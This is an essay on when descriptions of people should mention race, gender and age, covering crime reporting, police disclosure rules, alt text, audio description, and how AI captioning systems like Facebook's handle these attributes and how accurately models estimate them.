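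One objection is that if the scar and the tattoo identify him, the description would work almost as well without his race. Leaving out "Black" raises the expected number of matches from 0.02 to 0.08, which is still far less than one. The best reply is that a passer-by can see a man's skin colour from across the street but a scar only from close up, so skin colour helps the passer-by decide whom to look at more carefully. That argument supports mentioning what a witness could see, and The Diversity Style Guide accordingly allows a highly detailed description to include "skin color". It gives less support to using an identity term, which may be a guess.

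None of these guides specifies how much detail is enough. A practical check is to remove race from the description and see whether the rest would still help someone recognise the suspect. If it wouldn't, the description relies mostly on race and probably fits far too many people.

The rule should also apply to everyone. Kutztown University's *KU Style Guide*, whose wording closely follows AP's, gives a detailed sample description of a white man, about 6 feet tall and 200 pounds, in a plaid shirt and a Seattle Mariners cap. It adds that such descriptions "apply for all races". It also tells writers to remove the race once the police have caught the suspect or found the missing person. By then, readers no longer need it to identify that person.

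### When the police stay silent

Leaving out a suspect's background can also do harm. In 2024, a young man born in the UK attacked schoolgirls at a dance class in Southport, in north-west England. False claims about his nationality and immigration status spread online, and anti-immigrant riots followed in parts of the country.

*Police given new guidance on releasing suspects’ ethnicity and nationality* (The London Weekly) reports that national guidance at the time neither required police to release a suspect's ethnicity or nationality nor stopped them from doing so. Practice varied as a result. When a car hit people in Liverpool, the police quickly announced that the suspect was white and British to stop rumours of terrorism, in clear contrast with Southport. *Police told to reveal ethnicity of suspects after cover up claims* (Lithgow, 2025) reports that by the summer of 2025, critics were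 also accusing the authorities of covering up offences by asylum seekers.

On 13 August 2025, the National Police Chiefs' Council and the College of Policing, which sets professional standards for police in England and Wales, issued interim guidance. They advised forces to confirm the ethnicity or nationality of people charged in high-profile or sensitive cases, if they had it on record. College of Policing's *Forces encouraged to disclose ethnicity and nationality in specific cases* (2025) gives four criteria: a policing purpose, a risk to public safety such as rising tension, false information causing tension, and high media or social media interest. Individual forces still made the decisions, and the Home Office would decide whether to confirm anyone's immigration status.

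Sam de Reya, who leads on communications for the police chiefs, argued that false stories "can take hold in a vacuum" and that the police should fill it with facts. The Society of Editors, which represents British news editors, agreed. Its chief executive, Dawn Alford, also pointed to how fast speculation spreads online (Meadows, 2025, *SoE welcomes new national guidance for disclosing suspects’ details*). But experts warned that the change could put Muslims at risk and deepen mistrust between communities and the police, according to Mureithi (2025) in *What you need to know about plans to disclose suspects’ ethnicity*. Anti-racism campaigners called it "inhumane", according to Morning Star's *New police guidance to release suspects' ethnicity ‘inhumane’* (2025).

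The argument about rumours is serious, but it supports a narrower policy than the one the police adopted. The false claims about Southport concerned immigration and nationality, so a statement that the suspect was born in the UK answers them directly. Disclosing his ethnicity doesn't, and it might have made the rumour more convincing to people who assume that anyone who isn't white is an immigrant. An official who wants to correct a false claim should release the fact that contradicts it, whether or not that fact is the suspect's ethnicity.

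The criterion about media interest is harder to defend. It makes a fact easier to release because many people are asking for it, which is close to the curiosity that the German Press Council rejects. It also gives people who spread rumours some control over what the police disclose.

The College of Policing published permanent guidance, *Arrests, charges and judicial outcomes*, on 23 February 2026 to replace the interim guidance, after a public consultation with 265 responses. Under the new guidance, police "may consider" disclosing ethnicity or nationality when they arrest someone in a high-profile or sensitive case, and "should confirm" it when they charge someone in such a case. A senior officer makes the final decision about disclosure on arrest and has to record the reasons. Police can release a person's gender and age on arrest without meeting any of these criteria, unless the details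 would identify the person.

When police announce a suspect's ethnicity, a British editor must still decide whether it is genuinely relevant to the story, because Clause 12 has no exception for facts that the police have announced. It probably is relevant if the story is about a false rumour that the suspect's ethnicity disproves.

Limiting disclosure to high-profile cases may also lead people to guess about suspects in other cases. If the police regularly announce that a suspect is white and British, some people will take silence in the next case to mean that the suspect is neither. Sir Andy Marsh, who runs the College, promised that forces would release information "for all ethnicities and nationalities" when a case meets the criteria. That would make the rule even-handed, but it wouldn't stop people from guessing when a case doesn't meet the criteria.

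### Naming everyone's origin

A newspaper can remove that guesswork by stating every offender's origin. The Sächsische Zeitung, a daily in Saxony, eastern Germany, announced in July 2016 that it would do this for Germans as well as foreigners. *The Usual Suspects* (Keita, Renault and Valette, 2024) uses the change to study how such reporting affects attitudes to immigration.

The researchers combined 402,819 crime-related articles from German newspapers with the newspapers' market shares and with answers from 2014 to 2018 to the German Socio-Economic Panel, which surveys the same people repeatedly. No other newspaper had made the change, so they could compare people in places where the Sächsische Zeitung sold well with those in places where it didn't, before and after July 2016. National events, such as the arrival of many refugees, affected both groups, so if attitudes changed differently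 where the newspaper was popular, its new policy is a plausible cause.

The policy made crimes by Germans more prominent relative to crimes by foreigners, and native Germans became less concerned about immigration. *The Usual Suspects* attributes this to a break in the "implicit link between immigration and crime". When a newspaper names an offender's origin only if the offender is foreign, regular readers see many foreign offenders and few who are identifiably German. Once it names every offender's origin, they can see how many offenders are German.

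This is good evidence against selective mention, but it comes from one newspaper in one region. Market share only indicates how likely people were to read the newspaper, and local politics could have changed attitudes in Saxony at the same time. The survey measured concern about immigration, which may not predict how people treat a foreign neighbour. The study also can't show whether naming nobody's origin would have worked just as well. The effect presumably also depends on who the offenders are, because if most of the people in a newspaper's crime reports were foreign, stating every origin might strengthen readers' association of foreigners with crime.

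Selective reporting remains common in Germany. IamExpat's *German media disproportionately cover crimes where suspect is “foreign”* describes research by Hestermann, which found that the media over-report foreign suspects compared with police figures. Those figures put foreign suspects' share of violent crimes at 34.3% in 2024. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers counted a suspect as foreign if a report mentioned, say, Turkish parents, and many such people are German citizens.

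An experiment described by the Weizenbaum Institute, a research centre in Berlin, complicates the argument that openness builds trust. Participants with xenophobic attitudes found crime reports especially credible when they described the suspects as foreign nationals. Participants with hardly any such attitudes found the same reports less credible than versions that gave a German origin or none. Naming a foreign suspect's nationality may therefore increase trust among readers who suspect a cover-up and reduce it among some of the others. The experiment measured how credible people found an article, not what they thought of immigrants, so it doesn't contradict the findings from Saxony.

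### What an AI system can borrow

AP's requirement to make relevance explicit suits AI well, because a model can check whether its own draft meets it. If a summary says that a surgeon is Black, the model can look for an explanation of why this matters. If there isn't one, the model can add it or remove the mention of race. This is harder in a one-line caption, though the accompanying article may give the reason.

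Under the German rule about sources, a model that summarises a police statement shouldn't repeat the suspect's nationality just because the statement includes it. The practice of removing race after an arrest also applies, but it is harder for a model to follow. A newspaper can update its own article, while a model may retrieve an old police appeal months later, when the suspect is already in custody. The model should check whether the search is still on before repeating the suspect's race.

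A model asked to summarize the description of the man with the yellow bicycle might well write "a Black man in his twenties" and leave out the scar and the tattoo. That summary would be true, but it would fit thousands of people. A model should either pass on such a description whole or leave out the race.

Rules that depend on asking someone are much harder to apply to AI models. A reporter can phone a person and ask how they identify, but a model describing a photograph usually has only the person's appearance and perhaps a name. The American broadcasters tell journalists not to rely on either. A model that followed this advice could state a person's race only when a reliable text supplied it. AP's advice on age is hard to apply for the same reason, since a model can't tell from a face that a woman is 89.

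Complaints are a weaker check on AI than on newspapers. IPSO can examine an article after somebody objects to it, and the editor can explain the decision. A captioning system may describe millions of people who never see the captions. Even if they did, each caption might look reasonable on its own, although the system named race far more often for one group than for another. A developer would have to compare large numbers of captions to detect this.

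When a photograph appears beside an article, newsrooms can leave out a person's race without losing much information for most readers, who can look at the picture, but a blind reader depends on the description to know what the picture shows.

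## What blind readers are owed in alt text and audio description

Many accessibility specialists think describers should say what people look like far more often than a newspaper would, because blind readers depend on the description.

### The equal-access argument

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Sighted people see a person's skin colour, and form an impression of the person's gender and age, without having to ask.
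2. A description should give blind people an experience comparable to seeing the picture.
3. A description that leaves these attributes out therefore withholds information that sighted people get automatically.

*On Striving for Digital Inclusion* sets out the Cooper Hewitt design museum's general rule for describers, that "if you are able to see something it should be shared", and warns that "instincts for political correctness" tend to remove information. Tracey, one of the 25 screen-reader users whom Bennett and colleagues interviewed, said that if sighted people get clues from a photo, "we should be given comparable information". She thought that leaving such information out encourages the belief that blind people don't need it or don't make judgements based on it.

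The premise about sighted people is mostly true, but they see that someone has dark skin and infer from it that the person is Black. The argument therefore applies directly to skin colour and only indirectly to race.

The second premise depends on what "comparable" means. It can't mean the same information, because nobody could put everything in a photograph into words. Every detail also takes up the listener's time and attention, because a screen reader speaks one word at a time, whereas a sighted person can notice a cyclist's skin colour while looking at the bicycle.

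Every description leaves out most of the picture, and nobody thinks it unfair to blind readers when alt text omits the colour of a window frame. Anyone who argues that omitting race, gender or age is unfair therefore has to explain why these attributes are different. The best reason is that sighted people use them all the time, even when the picture is about something else.

### Describing only what serves the purpose

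The opposing view is that alt text should include only what serves the picture's purpose on the page. The web developer Archibald, in *Writing great alt text*, discusses a photograph of an Asian woman cycling past a café and a restaurant. For an article about a bicycle hire scheme, he suggests "A woman rides a Hire-a-bike along a city road". For an article about a dispute between the two businesses, he would describe only the storefronts. He argues that describing everything in the picture could bury the part that matters.

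The same test can show that an image needs no description. In *What is alternative text?*, Deeprose considers a stock photo of two people shaking hands. In an article about negotiation skills, he would mark it as decorative so that screen readers skip it. In an article about the lack of diversity in stock photos, he might describe the people's ethnicity, gender and clothes.

This view is hard to apply evenly. Archibald's caption for the hire scheme drops "Asian" but keeps "woman", although the cyclist's gender has no more to do with bicycle hire than her race does. Getty's *Alt Text*, a guide for the institution's digital books last updated in September 2025, tells writers to leave out skin tone and race unless the surrounding text gives them "a compelling reason". It has no such rule for gender, and one of its sample descriptions mentions "a man posing in front of a laundromat".

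The main international guidance, the World Wide Web Consortium's Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, doesn't cover when or how to describe a person's appearance. According to Bennett and colleagues, the guidelines suggest that a good description gives the most important information in the image that the surrounding text doesn't provide.

Other W3C guidance focuses on what an image is for. If a picture works as a payment button, for example, its alt text should be "Make Payment". W3C also publishes a decision tree for choosing alt text, which AFB's *Create Helpful Image Descriptions with the W3C's Alt Text Decision Tree* (2024) recommends as an extensive guide. But someone describing a portrait still has to decide whether the sitter's race is part of "the most important information". Bennett and colleagues point out that the person who decides often doesn't use a screen reader.

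Describers can also define a picture's purpose too narrowly. Archibald once wrote alt text for a photograph of himself, half hidden behind a plant, on a list of conference speakers. His name was already beside it, and a third of respondents to his online poll would have left the alt text empty. He was inclined to agree until Léonie Watson, an accessibility expert who is blind, persuaded him that the picture's humour mattered. He settled on "Jake, cheekily peering from behind a plant".

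### What readers assume when a description is silent

Archibald also asked whether alt text should mention skin colour. He thought it worth mentioning for a speaker describing their own experience of prejudice in the industry, but unnecessary for one talking about JavaScript performance. In *Thoughts on skin tone and text descriptions* (2021), Watson, who writes as Tink, suggested that someone who reads "a person" will probably imagine somebody like themselves. University of Colorado Boulder's *Identity and Inclusion in Alt Text* quotes her as saying "to you, you are your own normal".

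Haben Girma, a Black human rights lawyer who is Deafblind, wrote on Twitter that blind people so often tell her they thought she was white that it no longer surprises her. Her advice was "don't skip race. Don't leave room for harmful assumptions." Adegbite (2022) quotes the post in *The case for describing race in alternative text attributes* to support describing everyone's race.

Watson's and Girma's arguments differ slightly. A Black reader will picture a Black person if people imagine someone like themselves, but may picture a white person if people have learned to treat white people as the default. It hadn't occurred to Adegbite, who is Black, that books could have Black main characters until she read one in middle school. Her experience and the research on the "White male norm" both suggest a learned default. On either account, a white reader will usually picture a white person.

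Better captions would correct only some of these mistakes. Girma doesn't explain in her post why people thought she was white. Sophie, an Indian woman in the study by Bennett and colleagues, said that blind people had told her they thought she was blonde, or that she talked "like a white girl". They had apparently judged her by her voice, and no caption would have prevented that.

If readers assume that a person is white when a description doesn't mention race, describers have to mention white people's race too, or they will strengthen that assumption. Prototypr's *How to write an image description* advises mentioning identity when it is relevant, when the people in the photo have confirmed it and when the describer treats everyone consistently.

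Adegbite shows what a description can lose when it omits race. One of her examples is a photograph of Elizabeth Eckford, one of nine Black students who enrolled at an all-white school in Little Rock, Arkansas. The description "Woman walking ahead of crowd, with woman screaming behind her" leaves out the reason for the screaming. But even a strict relevance rule would require mentioning race here, so the example doesn't show that describers should mention it more often than such a rule requires.

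A picture that isn't about race is a better test of whether alt text should mention it. In *Representation in alt text*, Gustafson compares "Doctor Smith handing a file to a colleague" with a version that describes the doctor as a Black woman and the colleague as a Filipino woman who uses a wheelchair. A Black patient might feel more comfortable choosing this doctor, and someone who walks with a cane could guess that the office has wide pathways. A sighted patient would learn both things from the picture without asking. These details are useful to patients only if the photo shows the real staff.

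The argument is strongest when applied to many pictures. A reader loses little by imagining the wrong cyclist in one article about bicycle hire. But if every description leaves out race whenever it isn't the subject, a blind reader never finds out who usually appears in advertisements, in conference programmes or on company websites. Sighted people learn this without trying. Kai, whom Bennett and colleagues also interviewed, said that without such descriptions "you're going to assume" that the rest of the world is much like the world around you.

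A rule applied to each picture separately can't solve this. The University of Colorado Boulder asks describers whether an attribute is "essential to understanding the image in its context", and then quotes Watson's warning about omissions. The two pieces of advice conflict whenever an attribute isn't essential, as in most pictures.

### Museum rules

Museums have written some of the most detailed rules for describing people. Hanley and colleagues compare Cooper Hewitt's with those of the Museum of Contemporary Art (MCA) Chicago, which called its own rule on race "in development". Getty's guide takes a stricter approach to race than either:

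| | Cooper Hewitt | MCA Chicago | Getty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin tone | When clearly visible, on a five-step scale from light to dark | "Light-skinned" or "dark-skinned", when clearly visible and important to the content | Only for a compelling reason in the surrounding text |
| Race or ethnicity | "Black" or "white" if skin tone is obvious; terms such as "Asian" if known and verified | Terms such as "Black", "Latino" or "Asian" if obvious and known | Only for a compelling reason in the surrounding text |
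| Gender | If clearly performed, verifiable or both | If necessary for understanding, and both evident and verifiable | No rule |
| Age | Broad stages from "baby" to "older person" | Broad stages from "baby" to "older person" | No rule |

The accessibility consultant Sina Bahram advised both Cooper Hewitt and the MCA. According to Hanley and colleagues, he recommends describing skin colour but not ethnicity, because "one can be seen, and the other one is inferred". Cooper Hewitt's rule is slightly less strict. It lets describers use "black" and "white" where skin tone is obvious, as if these were just more precise colour words, but many readers will understand them as races.

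The MCA has a stricter rule on gender than Cooper Hewitt. It lets describers mention gender only when it is "evident and verifiable", while Cooper Hewitt accepts "clearly performed and/or verifiable". Cooper Hewitt's describers can therefore mention gender without checking how anybody identifies. Its example description of a 1967 drawing of a car refers to a man and to a woman in a red bikini, because gender is clearly performed and matters to the picture. In another example, two visitors play with an installation, and the description calls them "people" because the museum doesn't know how they identify. But it also mentions a halter top and long hair, from which many readers will guess a gender. Cooper Hewitt acknowledges that describing physical features tends to have this effect.

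Neither museum requires describers to check a person's age before stating it. A broad life stage is harder to get wrong than a number, though where "adult" ends and "older person" begins is a matter of opinion.

Cooper Hewitt also asks describers to say what people look like even when they name them. Its description of Amy Sherald's portrait of Michelle Obama, for example, mentions her "medium-dark skin rendered in grayscale". Readers who have never heard a description of a person can't learn her appearance from her name alone.

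Universities disagree about this too. Sam Fox School's *Writing Alternative Text and Image Descriptions* says that a headshot on its websites needs only the person's name, and tells writers not to assume race or gender. Carleton University's *Alt text should appear on some images* advises writers to describe people's age, race and gender instead of giving their names. On a staff page, a blind student would learn only each person's name from the first kind of description and only their appearance from the second, while a sighted student would learn both.

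### Audio description

Audio description is narration that tells blind audiences what is happening on a screen or stage. Dicapta (2024) reports that guidelines used to recommend leaving out race or ethnicity unless it was pivotal to the plot. This was meant to be inclusive by not drawing attention to differences, but it often made diverse groups less visible to blind audiences.

Netflix's *Audio Description Style Guide v2.5*, which was online in April 2024, tells describers to mention visible traits such as skin colour, hair texture, build and approximate age consistently for all the main and relevant supporting characters. It tells them not to guess a character's racial, ethnic or gender identity if they can't confirm it and the plot doesn't establish it. According to Fringe of Colour's *Screen Representation Through Audio Description*, Netflix also asks them to consider the plot and "the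 importance of representation".

The rule on consistency means describers less often have to decide whether a character's race is relevant. If the narrator gives each character's skin colour when they first appear, a listener has no reason to think one character's matters more than another's. The rule also works better in a film than in a single caption, because the describer can introduce the characters one by one and doesn't have to repeat the details in every scene.

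Audiences also need to tell the characters apart. Fryer (2023) argues in *Erasure or over-exposure?* that this is crucial to following and enjoying a work, and that it requires describers to rely on sensitive attributes such as race, age, gender, body shape and disability. She analysed audio introductions, which prepare blind audiences for a performance, and found that they fell short in describing personal characteristics.

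Her analysis was part of *Describing Diversity*, a project by the British audio description organisation VocalEyes and Royal Holloway, University of London. The project examined when and how theatre describers should mention visible markers of these characteristics. ArtsProfessional (2020) reported that the project's findings would be the basis for a common understanding of any changes to the practice.

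The choice of narrator can matter too. Bennett and colleagues mention that the audio description of *Black Panther*, a film with a mostly Black cast, drew criticism because the narrator was white and British. Critics objected that he appeared to be deciding what blind audiences would hear about the film.

### What screen-reader users want to know

The interviews by Bennett and colleagues give the fullest account of why blind people want to know these attributes. Seventeen of the 25 participants were people of colour, eleven were non-binary or transgender, and three were both. The first author, who is blind, recruited them through her contacts, including leaders of activist groups. The participants were therefore probably more comfortable discussing race and gender than most blind people, and more knowledgeable about bias in AI, so their reasons are more informative than the exact numbers.

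Nineteen participants wanted to know what people looked like when a conversation was about identity, whether openly or by implication, as in a discussion of police encounters. A sighted friend told Jay about a post containing a word that is only acceptable from members of a particular group. The friend looked up how the word is used and decided it was fine because the writer was a person of colour. Jay hadn't known the writer's race, and would probably challenge someone for using such a word without knowing theirs. Some participants stayed out of discussions about identity because they were afraid of making a mistake.

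About half wanted to "read a room", either to judge how openly they could speak or to find people like themselves. When Kai joined a large training group, everyone introduced themselves with a photo. Other members saw hers and invited her to a group for people of colour, but she couldn't have found them the same way. Sophie learned that a colleague was Black only when the colleague complained about her pay, and wished she had known earlier that they could talk about such things.

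About half also wanted to know who appears in media and advertisements. Sasqya has wavy, frizzy hair and trusts a hair product less if the people in its advertising don't have hair like hers. Hoang watches films with audio description before showing them to his children, so he can discuss with them how the characters are portrayed.

Ten wanted the information when they were looking for particular perspectives, such as an author from a certain background. Kai had to search several blogs and websites to find out whether a business's owner was a Black woman, which a sighted customer might have guessed immediately from a photo.

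In all these examples, the person's appearance was useful even though the picture was published for another purpose. These cases support the missing step in the equal-access argument, that sighted people use these attributes even when a picture is about something else.

The participants described their own appearance much less often than they wanted descriptions of other people's. Of the 22 who posted photos at least once a month, only three regularly stated their race, gender and disabilities, though not in every post. Most were writing for friends who already knew these details. Of the other 19, 11 said they would consider describing their appearance in a public post, and 16 said they would consider it when speaking about their identity. A describer should therefore ask whether the readers already know the person.

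Research by Stangl and colleagues, as summarised by Hanley and colleagues, also found that blind people wanted detailed information about the people in pictures, but their preferences varied between news, dating and social media. On social networks they wanted to know gender, race and physical appearance. People also see photos of strangers there, which may explain the apparent conflict with what Bennett's participants did.

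Stangl's participants disagreed in particular about mentioning race. According to Bennett and colleagues, some thought race mattered when an image concerned social justice, others wanted it mentioned every time as part of basic access, and a third group doubted that a describer could judge it accurately. Blind people disagree about this for much the same reasons as everyone else, so a developer can't settle the question by asking what "blind users" want.

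Some of Bennett's participants also saw risks in describing appearance too often. Marvelette worried that it would encourage racism and transphobia among blind people, though she didn't think anyone should withhold the information on principle. Yvonne feared that people from minorities would feel pressure to reveal more about themselves than they wanted to. Her concern is a good reason not to make anyone disclose their identity, but a weaker objection to describing what is plainly visible in a photo they chose to publish.

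### Skin tone or race?

Of the 25 participants, 24 preferred concrete visual details to identity labels when a describer can't confirm how someone identifies. Twenty-four also thought that AI descriptions would be more respectful if they described appearance without presuming identity.

Bennett and colleagues show how this could work with a photograph of someone walking down a street with a cane. If the describer knows how the person identifies, the description can begin "A Black, disabled, non-binary person". If not, it can say "a person with darker skin". For readers who know the person well, the name "Leila" may be enough. The American Anthropological Association's *AAA Guidelines to Create Image Descriptions* makes a similar distinction. Its sample description calls Nell "a white woman" because she identifies that way, but uses "light-skinned" for someone the describer doesn't know.

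Appearance terms have disadvantages for blind readers. Hoang found skin tone useful but ambiguous, and asked what "medium skin tone" means to someone who has never perceived colour. Marvelette tells blind audiences that she is Latina and has "caramel" brown skin, because some white blind people she has met don't realise how many shades of brown skin there are. Other participants worried that labels such as "light" and "dark" encourage colourism, prejudice based on how light or dark someone's skin is.

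Colour words can be useful to people who have never seen. Highline College's *Alt Text Tips From A Visually Impaired Person* (2025) passes on the advice to include colours, because people born blind know intellectually what green is and what others associate with it. But "medium" is a position on a scale rather than a colour, and the reader may not know where the scale begins or ends.

The more serious problem is that sighted people rarely stop at skin tone. They see dark skin, hair and facial features and usually conclude at once that someone is Black. A blind reader who hears only "medium-dark skin" gets part of that evidence and may not be able to draw the same conclusion. Two participants therefore thought that sighted describers should share any assumptions they make about someone's identity. This follows from the equal-access argument, but it also means passing on any mistakes in those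 assumptions.

The Be My AI users whom Xie and colleagues interviewed were similarly divided, with one preferring an appearance term and another welcoming an identity term. An appearance term is enough for many readers when it tells them all they wanted to learn from the identity term, but not for someone who wants to know whether a colleague might share their experience of racism.

When Bennett and colleagues did their interviews, most AI descriptions didn't mention race, gender or disability at all, so the participants were mostly judging something they hadn't used. Fifteen brought up bias in AI before the interviewer did. One participant, Parker, still preferred "something rather than nothing", even if some identities were wrong. Another, Sincere, objected that an AI description is often a blind person's first impression of a photo, and that a wrong one takes effort to unlearn. Nearly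 all wanted people to be able to control how AI describes them, for instance by letting it use the pronouns on their profile. The researchers advised companies not to deploy AI descriptions of appearance yet, and to build tools that help people write their own.

### The cost of length and the case for layers

Even readers who want this information don't always want all of it. Aqua sometimes describes themselves in their posts but doesn't repeat the description with every photo, because "the point is that I'm wearing this bracelet".

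Mentioning race, gender and age makes alt text longer. For the photograph of the doctor and patient, "A doctor talks to a patient" has six words. The version that gives both people's race, gender and approximate age has sixteen, which is more than the fifteen or so that Cooper Hewitt recommends for alt text. The added details don't tell the listener anything more about what the people are doing. On a page with thirty such photographs, the longer captions would add 300 words, and a screen reader speaking 200 words a minute would need another minute and a half to read them.

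One solution is to give readers a short description first, and a longer one if they want it. MCA Chicago's *Coyote* (2017) describes a tool the museum built to do this for more than 10,000 images on its website. A single text field would have been simpler, but it wouldn't have allowed both short and long descriptions, or several descriptions of the same picture. Volunteers sometimes submitted more than one, which MCA Chicago says revealed how subjective describing is.

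At Cooper Hewitt, screen readers read the short description by default, and visitors can choose to hear the long one. In one of the museum's examples, the short description of a photograph is "A man plays a tenor saxophone", and only the long one mentions his medium-dark skin. Most of its other examples follow the same pattern, so someone who hears only the short descriptions will learn many people's gender but few people's skin tone. The museum's general rule is that describers should share whatever they can see, but it applies fully only to visitors who choose the long descriptions.

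This is a reasonable compromise, but it doesn't answer Watson and Girma. A listener who hears "A man plays a tenor saxophone" will probably imagine him immediately, and may not ask for the long description because nothing in the short one suggests that their picture is wrong. Someone still has to decide what goes into the short version, and gender shouldn't go first simply because English makes it easy to include.

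Asking can also be uncomfortable. Eleven of Bennett's participants often wondered what people looked like and thought the information should be available, but all except one generally felt embarrassed to ask. Bassam wanted to know whether the new owner of an Asian business was Korean, but asked instead whether the previous owners had been a Korean family. A second layer that anyone can open spares people this discomfort, and an AI that answers questions in private presumably does too.

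Layered descriptions work best when the short version covers what serves the picture's purpose and the longer one describes everyone's visible appearance in the same way. For a public profile picture or a photograph of a company's staff, appearance belongs in the short version, because readers often use such pictures to find out who people are. An AI can write both versions with very little extra work, so developers have less excuse for offering only one than a museum with thousands of undescribed images.

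## What can be known from appearance

An AI can easily write two versions of a description, but both must be true, and a photograph may not show the facts a reader wants. Hanley and colleagues identify three sources of uncertainty in describing people and warn companies that resolving one doesn't resolve the others.

The most familiar limit on what an AI can tell from appearance is technical accuracy. A model may mistake a woman for a man because the light is poor, or because its training data included few women with short hair. Better software makes fewer of these mistakes.

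Better software can't determine a person's race or gender from a picture that doesn't contain the answer. Neither attribute has fixed boundaries, and a picture shows only part of what each involves. A statement about age is either right or wrong because everyone has a date of birth, and a face gives rough evidence of age. Gender identity isn't visible, though clothes and hair often hint at it. People may disagree about what makes a statement about race correct, because someone who counts as white in one country may not in another.

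The last source of uncertainty is social salience, or whether the attribute is worth stating. This depends on what the picture shows and on the relationships between the reader, the person pictured and the person who posted it. A description can be accurate and still miss what matters. In 2017 the artist Lior Zalmanson exhibited the descriptions that Facebook's software gave of famous photographs. The software described the picture of President Kennedy riding through Dallas moments before his assassination as "Ten people, car".

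Hanley and colleagues use a wheelchair to show that an accurate label can also give too much information. A model can probably recognise most wheelchairs with high confidence. A wheelchair is also a physical object that people can define and see, which makes it an easier case than "woman", "young" or "Asian". But however confident the model is, the describer still has to decide whether to mention the wheelchair, and that depends on the article. The wheelchair may be the reason for the photograph in an article about step-free access to a theatre, but mentioning it in a report on a chess tournament could draw attention to a player's disability for no reason.

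### How Facebook chose its words

Facebook's automatic alt text recognised items from a fixed list instead of writing free-form captions, so Facebook had to decide in advance which words the software could use.

According to Hanley and colleagues, 30 people looked at photographs from a random set of 200,000 and picked three to ten prominent concepts in each. Facebook kept 97 of the 200 most frequent concepts. It removed words for gender because it considered gender too personal and too dependent on culture to judge from a photo. It also removed adjectives such as "young" and "happy", whose meaning depends on context, and concepts such as "landmark" that were hard for software to learn.

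"Woman" was common enough to consider but was left off the list for other reasons. "Baby" and "child" stayed on the list, although "young" didn't. People mostly agree about who is a baby, whereas "young" could describe a student or a newly elected president. "Beard" and "jewelry" also stayed, and many listeners will guess a gender from either.

The software also had to meet a confidence threshold, which Hanley and colleagues report was about 80% for ordinary concepts and up to 98% for a few sensitive ones. A Facebook representative told a journalist that race would need much higher confidence than the default.

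Facebook set a high bar for including an item in a description, partly because of what blind users said in tests. Schiller and Farivar (2017) explain in *Accessibility Research* that a wrong item was often worse than a missing one. In their example, the software mistakes a small woman for a child, which could prompt the kind of embarrassing comment the company feared.

Facebook's team tried reading out how confident the software was about each item, but users found this ominous and robotic, and trusted the system less. The team dropped the numbers and began every description with "Image may contain". This is a weak substitute because it casts the same doubt on a tree as on a child, so the listener can't tell which one the software was barely confident enough to include.

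Even these sparse descriptions helped. *Automatic Alt-text* (2017), Facebook's paper on the system, describes a two-week trial that randomly assigned about 9,000 users of Apple's screen reader to have the feature or not. Schiller and Farivar report that 73% of respondents without the feature found it extremely hard to tell what photos were about, compared with 42% of those with it. Facebook had been most careful to remove the kind of information that describes people, but when it asked for suggestions, 26% wanted more detail about the people in the photos.

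In 2021 Facebook expanded the list to more than 1,200 concepts. It left out anything the software couldn't identify reliably, explaining that screen-reader users had called accuracy "paramount" (Facebook, 2021). It also evaluated the concepts by gender, skin tone and age. Hanley and colleagues found no statement about whether the rules on gender or race had changed.

### How sure is sure enough?

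A confidence threshold implies a judgement about how bad mistakes are. Suppose a correct mention of an attribute has a benefit *B*, a wrong one has a cost *C*, and saying nothing has neither. If the model is right with probability *p*, the average value of mentioning the attribute is *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*. This is greater than zero when:

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

At the threshold, *C*/*B* equals *p*/(1 − *p*). A threshold of 80% therefore implies that an error does 0.8/0.2, or 4, times as much harm as a correct mention does good. A threshold of 98% implies 0.98/0.02, or 49, times as much. Raising the threshold from 80% to 98% thus means treating errors as about twelve times worse relative to the benefit.

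The assumption that silence does no harm is doubtful, because readers may take someone to be white when a description leaves out race. If silence does harm *D*, the threshold falls to (*C* − *D*)/(*B* + *C*), and a developer who ignores that harm will set the threshold too high. For example, if an error does four times as much harm as a correct mention does good, and silence does harm equal to that good, the threshold is 60% instead of 80%.

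The rule also adds up gains and losses that belong to different people. When a description calls a stranger a woman, a blind reader gets most of the benefit, but the stranger bears much of the harm if they are actually a man or non-binary. The formula doesn't show that the reader's gain makes up for the stranger's loss. Someone who thinks the gain is too small can give *C* more weight, but must then justify the weight they chose.

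Hanley and colleagues write about confidence in a classification, but in its launch announcement Facebook promised a "minimum precision" of 0.8, with some concepts as high as 0.99. Precision is the share of a detector's reports that are correct, averaged over many photographs. Suppose a detector reports a child in 100 photos. In 60 of them it has a 95% chance of being right, and in the other 40 only a 60% chance. It will be right about 57 + 24 = 81 times, so it meets the standard. But if a wrong report does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the detector shouldn't have reported a child in those 40 photos. Applying the threshold rule requires a probability for each photograph, which an average doesn't provide.

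That probability should also be calibrated, so that the model is right about 90% of the time when it is 90% sure. Calibration makes *p* trustworthy but doesn't measure *B*. *B* is zero for the doctor's race on the clinic's page of opening hours, so the threshold is *C*/*C*, or 100%, and the model should leave race out however sure it is. If even a correct mention would mislead readers into looking for a reason, *B* is negative and no level of confidence is enough. *B* is large in the article about Black women in medicine, so the threshold is lower. A single threshold for every photograph assumes that the benefit is always the same, so it can't replace a relevance test.

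### How often models get it right

Two studies from 2026 report accuracy by group. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* tests models on choosing one of seven racial labels for photographs of faces. InternVL2.5, an openly available model, was the most accurate. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (Elobaid, 2026) tests Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and three small open models on images from two collections of videos of people talking. The table gives InternVL2.5's results on race for photographs that include some background, and Gemini's results on one of the video collections.

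| | Model | Overall | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, from seven options | InternVL2.5 | 69% | East Asian, 92% | Southeast Asian, 42% |
| Gender, from two options | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | Women, 98% | Men, 97% |
| Age, within five years | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63% | 18–29, 88% | 30–39, 40% |
| Skin tone, within one step on a six-step scale | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88% | Third-lightest, 100% | Lightest, 63% |

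Elobaid used only 120 images per group, so a gap of a few points means little. For example, on the other collection, Gemini was better at recognising men (99%) than women (94%). Google has since released much stronger models, and the best systems today probably make fewer errors.

The age results are poor even though the test was generous. It accepted any answer within five years of the person's age, and Gemini was still wrong for most people in their thirties. The small models did worst with older people. On the other collection, they came within five years for only 8% to 32% of people over seventy, most often guessing 60 or 65. A caption that says "a woman in her thirties" is therefore much riskier than one that says "an adult".

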